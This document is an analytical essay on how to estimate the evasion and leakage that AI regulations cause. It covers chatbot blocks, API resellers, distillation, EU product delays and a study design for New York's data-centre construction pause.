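When no panel exists, an analyst can still work out the highest and lowest rates that the available data allow. Suppose a country blocks a chatbot with 1 million daily users, and recorded visits from that country fall to zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each person uses only one chatbot and that nobody takes one up because of the block. Let V be the number of people who keep using the blocked chatbot by hiding their location, and S the number who switch to a rival that the block doesn't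 cover. Then:

Evasion rate = V / 1,000,000

Leakage rate = S / (1,000,000 − V)

Each additional piece of data narrows the range.

| What the analyst knows | Possible values of V | Evasion rate | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded visits fell to zero | 0 to 1,000,000 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Rivals also gained 300,000 users | 0 to 700,000 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 1 |
| At most 350,000 of the chatbot's users have a VPN | 0 to 350,000 | 0 to 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.46 |

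The 300,000 must exclude the growth that rivals would have had anyway, which the analyst could estimate from countries without a block. The 350,000 must include people who had a VPN before the block. If 150,000 users already had one and another 200,000 got one afterwards, counting only the 200,000 would set the ceiling on evasion too low.

These data can't raise the minimum evasion rate above zero, because people might be using their VPNs for something else. Raising it requires evidence about the blocked service itself. Suppose visits to the service from other countries rise by 120,000 more than expected, and the analyst is confident that the extra visits come from residents of the blocking country. The evasion rate is then at least 0.12, and leakage is at least 0.34.

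An analyst can check the method against the browsing panel. With network data alone, the analyst would see the restricted sites lose 50 hours and the unrestricted ones gain 10. The other 40 hours could be evasion or a real reduction, so the evasion rate would lie between 0 and 0.8 and the leakage rate between 0.2 and 1. The panel's figures, 0.6 and 0.5, fall inside those ranges. The ranges are wide, but reporting them is more honest than assuming that everyone who disappeared from the records had stopped.

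Search data don't narrow the range of possible evasion rates unless someone can convert searches into users. The published studies on Italy don't include a count of ChatGPT's users before the block, and they are compatible with any evasion rate from just above 0 to nearly 1.

If people use several chatbots, the formulas work better with counts of queries than with counts of users. When a person sends 6 of 10 daily queries to the blocked chatbot and 4 to a rival, the 6 count as evasion and the 4 as leakage.

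### Unofficial resellers

AI companies also restrict access themselves. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran. Because these limits are meant to reduce use abroad, the relevant figure is again the evasion rate. Unofficial resellers serve some of the excluded users, but their sales may not measure evasion directly.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited this market. They started with 2,113 papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 that had published their code. Of these, 92 projects sent queries to a commercial language model, and 21 of those used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same resellers, added any new resellers they found, and repeated the search until no more turned up. This produced 17 services and 187 papers. Most of the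 papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

The 23% figure (21 of 92 projects) shows that resale is common in research, but it doesn't measure how much restricted use gets through. The 92 projects include researchers in countries without restrictions, and some customers may have chosen a reseller because it was cheaper. The method also misses businesses and individuals who don't publish their code.

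Buyers also do not always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a "fingerprinting" method that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 tests (45.83%) failed. The failures were of different kinds, so this figure cannot be taken as the share of resold queries that never reach a restricted company's models.

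| Closest match to the answers | OpenAI and Google models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised model | 11 | 2 |
| Another model from the same company | 4 | 3 |
| A different company's openly available model | 3 | 1 |
| Total tests | 18 | 6 |

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so tests of its models are little help in measuring evasion of American companies' limits. In 3 of the 18 tests of OpenAI and Google models, the results pointed to an open model from another company. At that rate, about 830,000 of 1 million apparent sales would be queries that reached a restricted company. The other four failures matter less here because the customer still seems to have reached a model from the same company, in some cases a newer one.

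The adjustment is rough. It gives every test equal weight, although one popular model may account for most sales, and the other 14 resellers could be better or worse. The fingerprinting method also missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services in trials where the researchers knew the right answer.

A customer can also reach the right model but get much worse answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers saved money by cutting back the model's reasoning. Sales therefore overstate evasion, because some queries go to a different model and others get a weaker version of the right one.

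### Distillation

Counting queries can also understate leakage when a developer uses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company collects 10 million answers from a model it is not allowed to use, trains its own model on them, and then answers 10 billion customer queries. Even a perfect count of evasion would record only the 10 million queries. The 10 billion would appear as ordinary use of a domestic model, even though part of that model's ability came from the restricted one.

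US officials have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models. Even a complete record of the queries would not show how much a developer gained this way, because that depends on how good its models would have been without distillation.

One way to express the gain is as the share of the gap with the restricted model that distillation closes:

Share of gap closed = (score with distillation − score without it) / (restricted model's score − score without it)

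Suppose the restricted model scores 80 on a test and a model distilled from it scores 70. If the distilled model's developer would have reached 60 without distillation, distillation closed half the gap. If the developer would have reached 68, it closed a sixth. Finding out which is right would require training the same model without the restricted model's answers. The developer is best placed to do that, but has little reason to publish the result.

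## Whether companies leave: threats, launches and investment

AI companies often warn governments that strict rules will drive research and investment abroad. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) makes this argument in detail. It responds to a British government proposal to allow AI models to be trained on copyrighted works unless the rights holder opts out. OpenAI wanted a broad copyright exception with no opt-out.

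OpenAI argued that data centres are long-term commitments, so companies build them where the law clearly permits training, and researchers then gather where the training happens. It cited its Stargate project, saying that American copyright exceptions made it possible to invest $500 billion in the United States. It also warned that stricter British rules would make it harder to expand its research staff in the UK. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government expressed a similar worry in its consultation, that tougher copyright law could make the UK "a less attractive location for AI development".

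The consultation asked respondents to quantify the effect on their own organisation where possible, but OpenAI gave no figure for the jobs or investment that would move. Stargate is also weak evidence about copyright, because the United States has plentiful capital and a large home market as well as permissive law.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the wider claim that safety rules hold back AI development. Companies say that compliance diverts money from research, that reviews delay products, and that talent and capital leave. Abiri replies that China, the rival they usually name, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that the search company Baidu had to delay its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri also cites a British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under supervision, in which firms that completed the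 tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

The Chinese example undermines the claim that competitors face no rules, but a company leaving Britain could go to the United States instead. The 6.6 figure compares successful firms with all others, and investors might have preferred those firms anyway. Abiri also treats a survey about digital assets as if it were about AI. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be very costly. The rebuttal therefore shows that regulation doesn't necessarily drive companies away, but it can't establish that companies would stay under a particular rule.

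### Why a threat is weak evidence

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. The Act came into force at the start of August 2024, and OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in Europe in late February 2025, according to Euronews (2025).

A company can threaten to leave at little expense, and the threat may change a rule. Suppose a rule would cost a company €100 million, and a threat has a 5% chance of persuading lawmakers to drop it. The threat has an expected value of €5 million to the company, even if it doesn't intend to leave. Companies that would leave and companies that would stay both have a reason to make the threat, so a threat doesn't help outsiders tell which companies would leave.

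A company that threatens to leave but stays was not necessarily bluffing. Lawmakers may have softened the rule in response, and the company might have left if they hadn't. The most informative cases are those in which a government passed the rule unchanged despite the threat.

Surveys of intentions have similar problems. Abiri cites one by the industry group Tech Nation, in which 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders who consider moving may not do so. The group's evidence also pointed to shortages of talent and of capital for growing firms. A company can also move its legal headquarters without moving its engineers.

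### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Companies' release decisions are better evidence than their threats. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Those percentages correspond to about 41 and 26 releases, so the study's total of 68 cases appears to count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places.

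GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data-protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data. The EU and the UK have similar data-protection laws, but GovAI suggests that the EU had more delays than the UK because its regulators enforced these laws more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to AI.

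Markeviciute (2026) reported the study as showing that data-protection rules were stalling AI adoption, but the study counts releases rather than users. A release that few people wanted has the same weight as one that millions wanted. Only one top-ranked model was delayed. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached Europe 71 days late, but European developers could build on the model from the day of its American launch.

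GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the data end. Delays became rarer over time, and there were none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Regulators may have clarified the rules, or companies may have become better at complying and had more to gain from selling everywhere.

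News reports cover a wider range of products, including some that are not language models.

| Product | Delay in the EU |
|---|---|
| Google's chatbot, 2023 | 1 month after the company suspended its planned launch |
| Sora, 2024 | 2 to 3 months after the US launch |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | About 5 months |
| Google's AI Overviews, 2024 | 9 months, and then in only eight countries |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 18 months |
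| Meta's Llama 4, 2025 | Left out of the initial release |
| Siri AI on iPhones, 2026 | Still unavailable in early November 2026 |

CTech reports the first case, in which Google acted after the Irish data-protection regulator said it had too little information. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* covers Google's AI Overviews and Meta's products, and *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) gives the dates for Apple Intelligence. Five of the seven products eventually reached the EU, so a count taken in the first few weeks after an American launch would have greatly overstated how many companies had given up on the market.

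### Was Siri AI blocked or held back?

The reasons for a delay are often disputed. In June 2026 Apple announced a new version of its voice assistant and withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Apple says the law would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' private data and control over their apps. It proposed to route rivals through an intermediary program that it would introduce over 18 months, but the European Commission refused. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple alone had decided to withhold the product.

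There are at least two other explanations. Aymeric relays a Bloomberg report that Apple hoped frustrated customers would turn public opinion against the regulator. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that the product wasn't finished. But Apple did release Siri AI on Macs in the EU, where it already works in French, so being unfinished doesn't easily explain its absence from iPhones. The Mac release doesn't show whether Apple faced a real legal barrier or was bargaining, because either way it would withhold Siri AI from the devices in dispute.

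CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers believe American companies delay launches to make a political point. Even so, withholding a product is stronger evidence than a threat, because the company loses sales and annoys its customers.

These delays are mostly not leakage. When Apple withholds an assistant from Europeans, use in the EU falls, but Americans don't use it more. All four companies in GovAI's study are American, so a late European launch did not move their research out of Europe. Delays could still cause leakage indirectly. Apple says app developers in the EU can't test the new features on iPhones, which gives a European company a reason to do that work elsewhere.

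Not every gap in European access comes from European rules. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, and suggests that American security concerns may now be the greater obstacle to access.

### Investment after the data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so researchers have had longer to look for an effect on investment. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who reviewed recent empirical work and concluded that the GDPR is not the main reason Europe trails the United States in technology. Bradford accepts that compliance is costly, especially for small firms, but considers shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets more important.

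We can learn little about leakage from that conclusion, because a law can explain a small part of the gap and still have a high leakage rate. Suppose American start-ups raise €50 billion a year more than European ones, and the GDPR moved €2 billion a year of investment from Europe to the United States. The law then accounts for €4 billion of the gap, or 8%, because Europe has €2 billion less and America has €2 billion more. The leakage rate is still 1, because all the investment that Europe lost went to America.

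American investment would be a poor comparison here because it includes the money that moved from Europe. Difference-in-differences would put the fall in Europe at €4 billion, twice the true figure. Countries that attract few of Europe's investors would make a better comparison, though they may differ from Europe in other ways.

The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. An investor who backs a firm in Boston instead of one in Berlin avoids little regulation if both plan to sell to Europeans. The law gives investors more reason to prefer firms that serve only Americans, which would shift investment without relocating any service for Europeans.

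### Where AI is built and where it is used

British copyright law restricts AI training that takes place in the UK, so a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. *Permission to learn*, by the British think tank Onward, notes that none of the most prominent language models are trained in the UK. Even Stability AI, a London company, says it trains entirely abroad.

This is better evidence of relocation than OpenAI's warning, since it concerns where companies have trained their models. But it doesn't show how much training moved abroad because of copyright law. Developers also need chips and cheap power, and a company facing copyright claims in Britain has a legal reason to stress that it trained elsewhere. If the law did push the training abroad, leakage could be close to 1, because the developer can train the same model in America and sell it to British customers.

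Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends largely on where the AI is used. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the Act covers systems that companies sell or put into service in the EU, and systems whose output people use there. A developer that moves from Paris to San Francisco is still covered if it keeps its European customers, so it must comply, find a loophole or give up the EU market.

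Withdrawal can be rational even when compliance is cheap. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing a system into line with the Act, while its highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Suppose a company earns €2 billion worldwide and makes €50 million in profit from European customers. A 7% fine would be €140 million, so if the company expects more than about a 35% chance of such a fine each year, leaving the EU would be more profitable than staying. Because the fine depends on global revenue, a company with few European customers has the most reason to leave.

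Yew and colleagues also describe ways to stay in the market while avoiding the Act. A company could have a person formally make each decision based on the AI's advice, then argue that the product isn't autonomous enough to count as an AI system. People tend to follow such advice, so the risk might hardly change. The researchers found little documentation of companies doing this so far, and base their predictions mostly on how firms have responded to other laws.

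A developer gains little by leaving California or New York if the AI safety laws those states have passed still apply to products it offers there. To test whether the laws drive developers away, researchers could compare where developers hire and train models before and after each law. A change of headquarters would be a poor test, since companies also move because of taxes and housing costs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, finds that governments still disagree on definitions and scope. Those differences could help researchers, because a law that covers only some developers leaves others as a comparison group.

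### One strict standard everywhere

A rule tied to use can also cause negative leakage, if companies find it cheaper to apply one standard worldwide than to maintain several versions. This is called the Brussels effect. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it. If an AI rule leads a company to remove a risky feature for 10 million Europeans, and the company also removes it for 4 million people elsewhere to simplify its product, leakage is −0.4.

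The effect is probably weaker for software features than for phone sockets. A second production line is expensive, whereas a company can often switch a feature off by country, as Apple did with Siri AI. Rules about training may spread further, because training a separate model for Europe costs far more than switching off a feature there. A developer that must exclude certain data from its European model might exclude it from all its models.

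Evidence of a Brussels effect must show that companies changed their conduct outside the EU and would not have done so without the EU rule. Public documents alone can't show this. The AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 of them in August. Anyone, inside or outside the EU, can read those summaries, but they don't show whether a developer changed what it trained on.

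Information that companies disclose to one government doesn't automatically reach others either. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* suggests that the US government consider requiring American companies to give it the information they must give the EU. Such a rule would be largely unnecessary if they already did so.

Voluntary commitments make it harder to attribute a change in company behavior to any single law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most risk management of this kind was still voluntary. A researcher could compare developers that sell in Europe with similar ones that don't. If only those selling in Europe changed their American products after the Act became enforceable, a Brussels effect would be the likely explanation.

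### Competition between regulators

Lancieri and colleagues model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Companies that face tougher enforcement can still leave the market. The game can end with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

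Governments also compete internationally for investment, and companies play them off against one another. The model has four possible outcomes, each with different implications for leakage.

| Outcome | What happens | Likely leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries set their own rules and accept some evasion | Positive, but modest if compliance is cheap |
| Harmonisation | Governments agree on similar rules | Low, because moving gains a company little |
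| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's rules worldwide | Negative |
| Fragmentation | Companies build separate products or abandon markets | Low for services, because companies can't easily serve a closed market from abroad |

The last column is an inference from the model, which does not estimate leakage or attach probabilities to the outcomes. The model is useful because it shows that the response to a rule depends on what other governments do. The journal version, Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off in which governments that accept differences between their rules risk companies exploiting those differences, while governments that close off their markets lose the benefits of scale.

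Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to be largely fragmented, with governments insisting on their own rules for computing infrastructure and training data and cooperating where it benefits them. They consider worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They also suggest that the Trump administration's looser approach to AI may encourage companies to move to the United States. A developer restricted in where it can train has the most to gain from moving, because one that moves but keeps selling to Europeans must still follow the AI Act.

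## The data and research design a credible estimate needs

To find out whether a rule made developers move, researchers need to know where computing, customers and staff were before and after it took effect. Companies hold most of that information and publish little of it.

### What is public and what is missing

| Data needed | Who holds it | Public now | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and owner of chips | Chipmakers, server makers, customs offices, buyers | Estimates of national totals and of the largest owners' holdings | Totals by state or site |
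| Data-centre power | Utilities, grid operators, permit offices | Connection queues, permits, satellite-based estimates for large sites | Metered use by site, most sites under 100 megawatts |
| Who rents computing, and from where | Cloud providers | Large deals that companies announce or journalists uncover | Customers' home countries and the location of the servers they rent |
| Large training runs | Developers and their cloud providers | Estimated training computation for many released models | Where each run took place, unreleased models |
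| Model use by true location | Model providers | Traffic estimates, search data, a few browsing panels | Use through location-hiding tools, use of downloaded models |
| Company and staff moves | Company registries, tax and payroll agencies | Registrations, office openings, job adverts | Which work moved, and why |

Much of the public data on chips, data centres and training comes from Epoch AI, whose databases are free to download. Its *AI chips* lists a database of chip sales and another, launched in October 2026, that uses customs records to estimate each country's share. *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) describes a third, which tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. Ownership and use differ greatly because most leading AI developers rent their chips. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and four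 of the five rent some of it to others.

Epoch AI's data centre database is the most useful one for studying a construction freeze. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Its analysts find sites through news reports and satellite images, then count the cooling units outside each building to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The estimates are usually less precise. About 80% should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140.

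Incomplete coverage adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the database shows that a rule moved 46 megawatts elsewhere. If the database covers leaked capacity at the same rate as AI computing in general, the full amount is 100 megawatts, but it could be from 58 to 153. Coverage is probably better than average in the United States, where most of the listed sites are, and worse for small sites.

The database also includes planned data centres only after construction has started, which would badly distort a study of New York. If the state stopped a project at the permit stage and a replacement was built in Ohio, an analyst using only this database would see the increase in Ohio but not the reduction in New York.

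Mixing capacity with consumption causes a different error. Epoch AI reports that average consumption at these data centres is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. If a freeze prevents 100 megawatts of capacity and metered demand in other states rises by 70 megawatts, dividing the second figure by the first gives leakage of 0.7, but the true value is probably close to 1.

A correction to a database can look like leakage. On April 30, 2026, Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to its estimates for China. A researcher who compared a version from early April with one from May would see a jump in China's computing capacity, although the chips had arrived over several years. Researchers should save dated copies and compare figures only within a single version. Coverage of Chinese computing clusters is also limited, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on them as lower bounds.

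Epoch AI's database records the computation, cost and hardware behind more than 3,200 AI systems. It would help an analyst see whether a cap reduced the size of training runs, but not whether a run had moved abroad.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

Disclosure laws fill few of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 operations. They must also record the computation and energy they used, but only regulators can request these records, and the public can't see them. A separate EU rule requires operators of all but the smallest data centres to report their energy use every year, but the Commission publishes only combined figures.

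California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. These laws help an analyst list the largest released models, but neither requires developers to disclose publicly where they trained a model or where its users live.

The data-centre bill that New York's legislature passed in June would add more useful data. According to DLA Piper, nearby residents would receive a notice with detailed projections of a project's energy and water use before a public hearing on it. Those notices would describe the projects New York might lose, but researchers would still lack equivalent records from the states where those projects might go instead.

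Chips could also report their own location. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of whether this would help enforce export controls. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. A slow answer proves much less, because a poor connection can cause the same delay as a long distance. The method also can't show who is using the chip remotely.

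### Mining pools as a reporting template

Bitcoin mining had the same problem until some of the companies that could see miners' locations agreed to share data. Four mining pools sent the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance totals for each location, without identifying any miner (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

These totals were detailed enough to show miners moving within China. In 2020, Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, as miners followed cheap hydropower.

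The mining pools' data was more credible because it could be checked against an independent total. Anyone can estimate the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network from public records, and George and colleagues found that this estimate and the pools' data moved together from month to month. The amount of mining that the pools' data had placed in China was also close to the amount the network lost after the ban. Miners also had a reason not to disguise their location, because routing through a distant server slows their connection and makes them less likely to earn new coins.

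AI companies could report in a similar way.

| | Cloud provider | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Chip-hours, in H100-equivalents | Queries and active users |
| Location of the machines | State or country of the data centre | State or country of the data centre |
| Location of the customer | Headquarters of the parent company | Billing address and network location, as separate counts |
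| Frequency | Monthly | Weekly |
| Outside check | Chip sales and metered electricity | A browsing panel |

Cloud providers know where their own data centres are, so data on where the computing happens is more reliable than it was for mining. Data on where the customer is located is less reliable, because a company can rent through a foreign subsidiary and an individual can use a VPN.

Comparing users' billing addresses with the places they appear to connect from would reveal some of those hiding their location. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users with billing addresses in a country. Before a ban, 30,000 of them connect from abroad on a typical day, mostly because they are travelling. If 80,000 appear to connect from abroad after the ban, about 50,000 are probably disguising their location. The comparison misses free users who never gave a billing address.

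The outside checks would also be weaker than for Bitcoin. Most companies don't disclose exact chip sales, so Epoch AI has to estimate the totals, often with significant uncertainty. The Bitcoin mining pools took part voluntarily, but if cloud providers could choose, those with many customers from restricted countries would have good reason to stay out, so the reports would probably understate remote access.

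### Confidentiality

Cloud companies would have reasonable objections to publishing state-level figures. Thousands of miners share a pool, so a provincial total reveals little about any one of them. But a large AI data centre may serve a single customer, and competitors could infer from a jump in its state's figures when that customer began training a new model.

Even a combined total can reveal a single company's data. If a state has two cloud providers and the published total is 500 megawatts, each can subtract its own capacity to find the other's. Statistical agencies therefore often withhold a figure when fewer than three companies contribute to it or when one accounts for most of it. They can also combine the figures for small states or delay publication by several months.

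These protections would hide much of the data a leakage study needs, because the withheld figures would often be those for the largest sites. It would be better for companies to give exact figures to a statistical agency legally bound to keep them secret. Approved researchers could run their analysis there and publish only the leakage estimate and its margin of error. Companies would still have to trust the agency's security, and outsiders couldn't fully check the result.

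Users' privacy is harder to protect. Counting users by state reveals little about anyone, but a company that gets better at detecting disguised locations is also building a list of people who may be breaking a ban. A government could demand that list. For a ban on a chatbot, a panel of volunteers who agree to tracking may be better than requiring companies to report, even though volunteers may not be typical users.

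Security is a weaker objection to publishing the locations of large sites, because satellite images already show where most of them are. It is a stronger objection to publishing which customers use which building.

### When leaked activity lands in the comparison group

Even with good data, an estimate can be wrong if the rule also affects the places used for comparison. Suppose state A restricts data centres, state B does not, and neither would have changed without the rule.

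| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the rule | 100 MW | 90 MW | −10 MW |
| B, without it | 100 MW | 104 MW | +4 MW |

Difference-in-differences subtracts B's change from A's and gives −14, which double-counts the 4 megawatts that moved from A to B. The true effect in A is −10, leakage is 4/10, or 40%, and the net effect is −6. A government that reported −14 as its total reduction would be claiming more than twice the actual figure.

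The error shrinks with more comparison states. If the same 4 megawatts were spread evenly over ten states, each would gain 0.4 megawatts and the estimate would be −10.4. That is accurate enough for the reduction at home, but the increase in each state would be too small to detect. A study may therefore need one set of states to measure the reduction and another to measure the increase.

One solution is to use places that leaked activity can't reach as the comparison group. Suppose activity would have grown by 20% everywhere without the rule. It goes from 100 to 110 in A, from 100 to 124 in B, and from 100 to 120 in a distant state, C. Comparing A with C shows that the rule reduced activity in A by 10, and comparing B with C shows that it increased activity in B by 4.

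For AI, it is hard to be sure that any jurisdiction C is unaffected by A's restriction. During a chip shortage, chips that A doesn't install could go anywhere, including C. C's growth would then be too high to serve as a baseline, so the analyst would overestimate the reduction in A and underestimate the increase in B. Both errors make leakage look lower than it is.

Another solution is to measure how exposed each place is and test whether outcomes vary with exposure, as Myers and colleagues did with driving distance to abortion clinics. Network delay is the obvious equivalent for computing, and it would work for services that need a near-instant response, such as financial trading. But delay makes little difference to a training run, and a chatbot's user would hardly notice the few hundredths of a second between New York and Texas.

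Shared developers are probably a better measure of exposure, since a company that loses a site may enlarge one it already owns. An analyst could compare developers within one state, which keeps local power prices and politics the same. Suppose developers with a stalled New York project expand their Ohio sites by 30%, while other developers there expand by 20%. If the first group started with 1,000 megawatts in Ohio, it added about 100 megawatts more than it would have at the others' growth rate. That figure would be too high if the first group used grid capacity that the others would otherwise have taken.

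The analyst can also use one model to estimate effects in both the sending and receiving places, as George and colleagues did. This shows how errors in the two estimates are related, which affects the margin of error for leakage. Each group should have its own coefficient, to avoid the kind of misreading that seems to have lowered the published mining result.

### Timing, trends and single cases

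People often act before a rule takes effect, and what they do determines whether an estimate of the rule's effect is too high or too low. George and colleagues point out that their estimate of the ban's effect would be too low if some miners had left China early. They found no sign of early departures in electricity use or equipment exports, although Inner Mongolia had published draft limits on new mining projects three months before the national ban.

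A construction freeze is more likely to cause a rush for approvals before it starts. Suppose a state normally approves 100 megawatts a quarter, but approves 160 in the quarter before a freeze and 20 in the quarter after. Comparing those two quarters shows a fall of 140 megawatts. But together they total 180 megawatts instead of the usual 200, so the true reduction so far is 20. The baseline should end before developers could have known about the rule, and the totals should include the rush.

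A government may also restrict an activity that is already leaving. China's share of Bitcoin mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the national ban, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%. An analyst who used September 2019 as the baseline would attribute 20 months of earlier change to the ban, an error that George and colleagues avoided by adjusting for existing trends. (A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less mining, because the world total can grow.)

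New York has the opposite problem, because it acted after a surge in requests to connect to its grid. Requests might well have fallen in 2026 without any order, just as an unusually hot summer tends to be followed by a cooler one.

Growth in AI computing makes diverted projects hard to detect. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If states without a freeze would together add 10,000 megawatts in a year, a forecast that is off by 5% has an error of 500 megawatts, which is larger than a diversion of 150 megawatts.

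When capacity is growing rapidly, the estimate can also depend heavily on whether analysts compare growth in megawatts or in percentages. Suppose the restricted state goes from 100 megawatts to 110, while the average comparison state goes from 400 to 480. If the restricted state would have added the same 80 megawatts without the rule, the rule prevented 70 megawatts. If it would have grown by the same 20%, the rule prevented 10. Analysts should choose between the two measures before they see the results, by checking which better predicts the state's growth in the years before the rule.

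When a single state adopts a rule, ordinary margins of error are unreliable. Researchers can instead pretend that each of the other states adopted it and see how often a change as large as the real one appears. The number of suitable states limits how convincing this test can be. *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026) reports that 14 states had floated bans like New York's by July 2026. Excluding them would leave about 35. If New York's change were larger than the change in any of the 35, the p-value would be 1/36, or 0.03. With only 15 states left, the p-value could not go below 1/16, or 0.06, however large New York's change was.

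Construction is also slow, so a freeze that stops a permit in 2026 may not reduce operating capacity until 2028, and a replacement could take just as long. Analysts can count permits and construction starts for an earlier indication, but they should report these counts separately from operating capacity because many projects are never finished.

### A protocol for New York

New York's pause presents most of these difficulties, but researchers can still study it credibly if they collect baseline data soon and publish their plan before seeing the results.

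Megawatts of data-centre capacity would be the main unit, because the order sets its threshold in megawatts. The study should also count sites of 20 to 50 megawatts, to catch developers who split a large project into smaller ones. H100-equivalents could serve as a second unit for readers who are more interested in the pace of AI development than in the grid.

The baseline would be a list of every data centre planned at the end of May 2026, before the legislature passed its bill on June 4 and six weeks before the order. The state grid operator publishes its connection queue as a spreadsheet. Researchers should save the May version, since companies can later withdraw or change their requests. They would then drop factories and other loads that aren't data centres, and match each remaining project to its permit records.

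Most projects on such a list would never be built. Researchers could estimate how many would have been built by sorting them by stage and applying the completion rates of similar projects in comparison states over the same years. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Stage at the end of May 2026 | Capacity planned | Share completed by 2030 in comparison states | Expected in New York without the order |
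|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request only | 8,000 MW | 2.5% | 200 MW |
| Site secured, state permit application incomplete | 1,500 MW | 20% | 300 MW |
| State permit application complete, so exempt | 500 MW | 60% | 300 MW |

The order covers the first two groups. Without it, the state would have expected 500 megawatts from them. If 200 megawatts from these groups are running by 2030, the estimated reduction in New York is 300 megawatts. The exempt projects, from which the state also expected 300 megawatts, provide a check on this estimate. If developers complete only 150 megawatts of the exempt projects, something other than the order is probably holding back construction in New York, and the estimated reduction is too high.

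Comparison states should have had growth similar to New York's before May 2026 and no freeze of their own. Texas and Oregon therefore cannot serve as comparisons once their permit pauses begin. States where New York's developers already have sites, and neighbours such as Pennsylvania and New Jersey, are likely destinations for displaced projects, so they should be excluded from the comparison group and used to estimate the increase elsewhere.

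Researchers would then follow each project and its developer every six months.

| What happens to a 100 MW project | Reduction in New York | Increase elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Opens on time | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinks to 45 MW | 55 MW | Any extra capacity the developer adds elsewhere |
| Opens one year late | 100 MW for one year | Any chips installed elsewhere during that year |
| Cancelled, and the developer enlarges another site by 80 MW | 100 MW | 80 MW, unless the developer had already planned the expansion |
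| Cancelled, with no visible replacement | 100 MW | Unknown |

These amounts apply in full only to projects that would otherwise have gone ahead. For other projects, researchers would multiply the amounts by the completion rates above.

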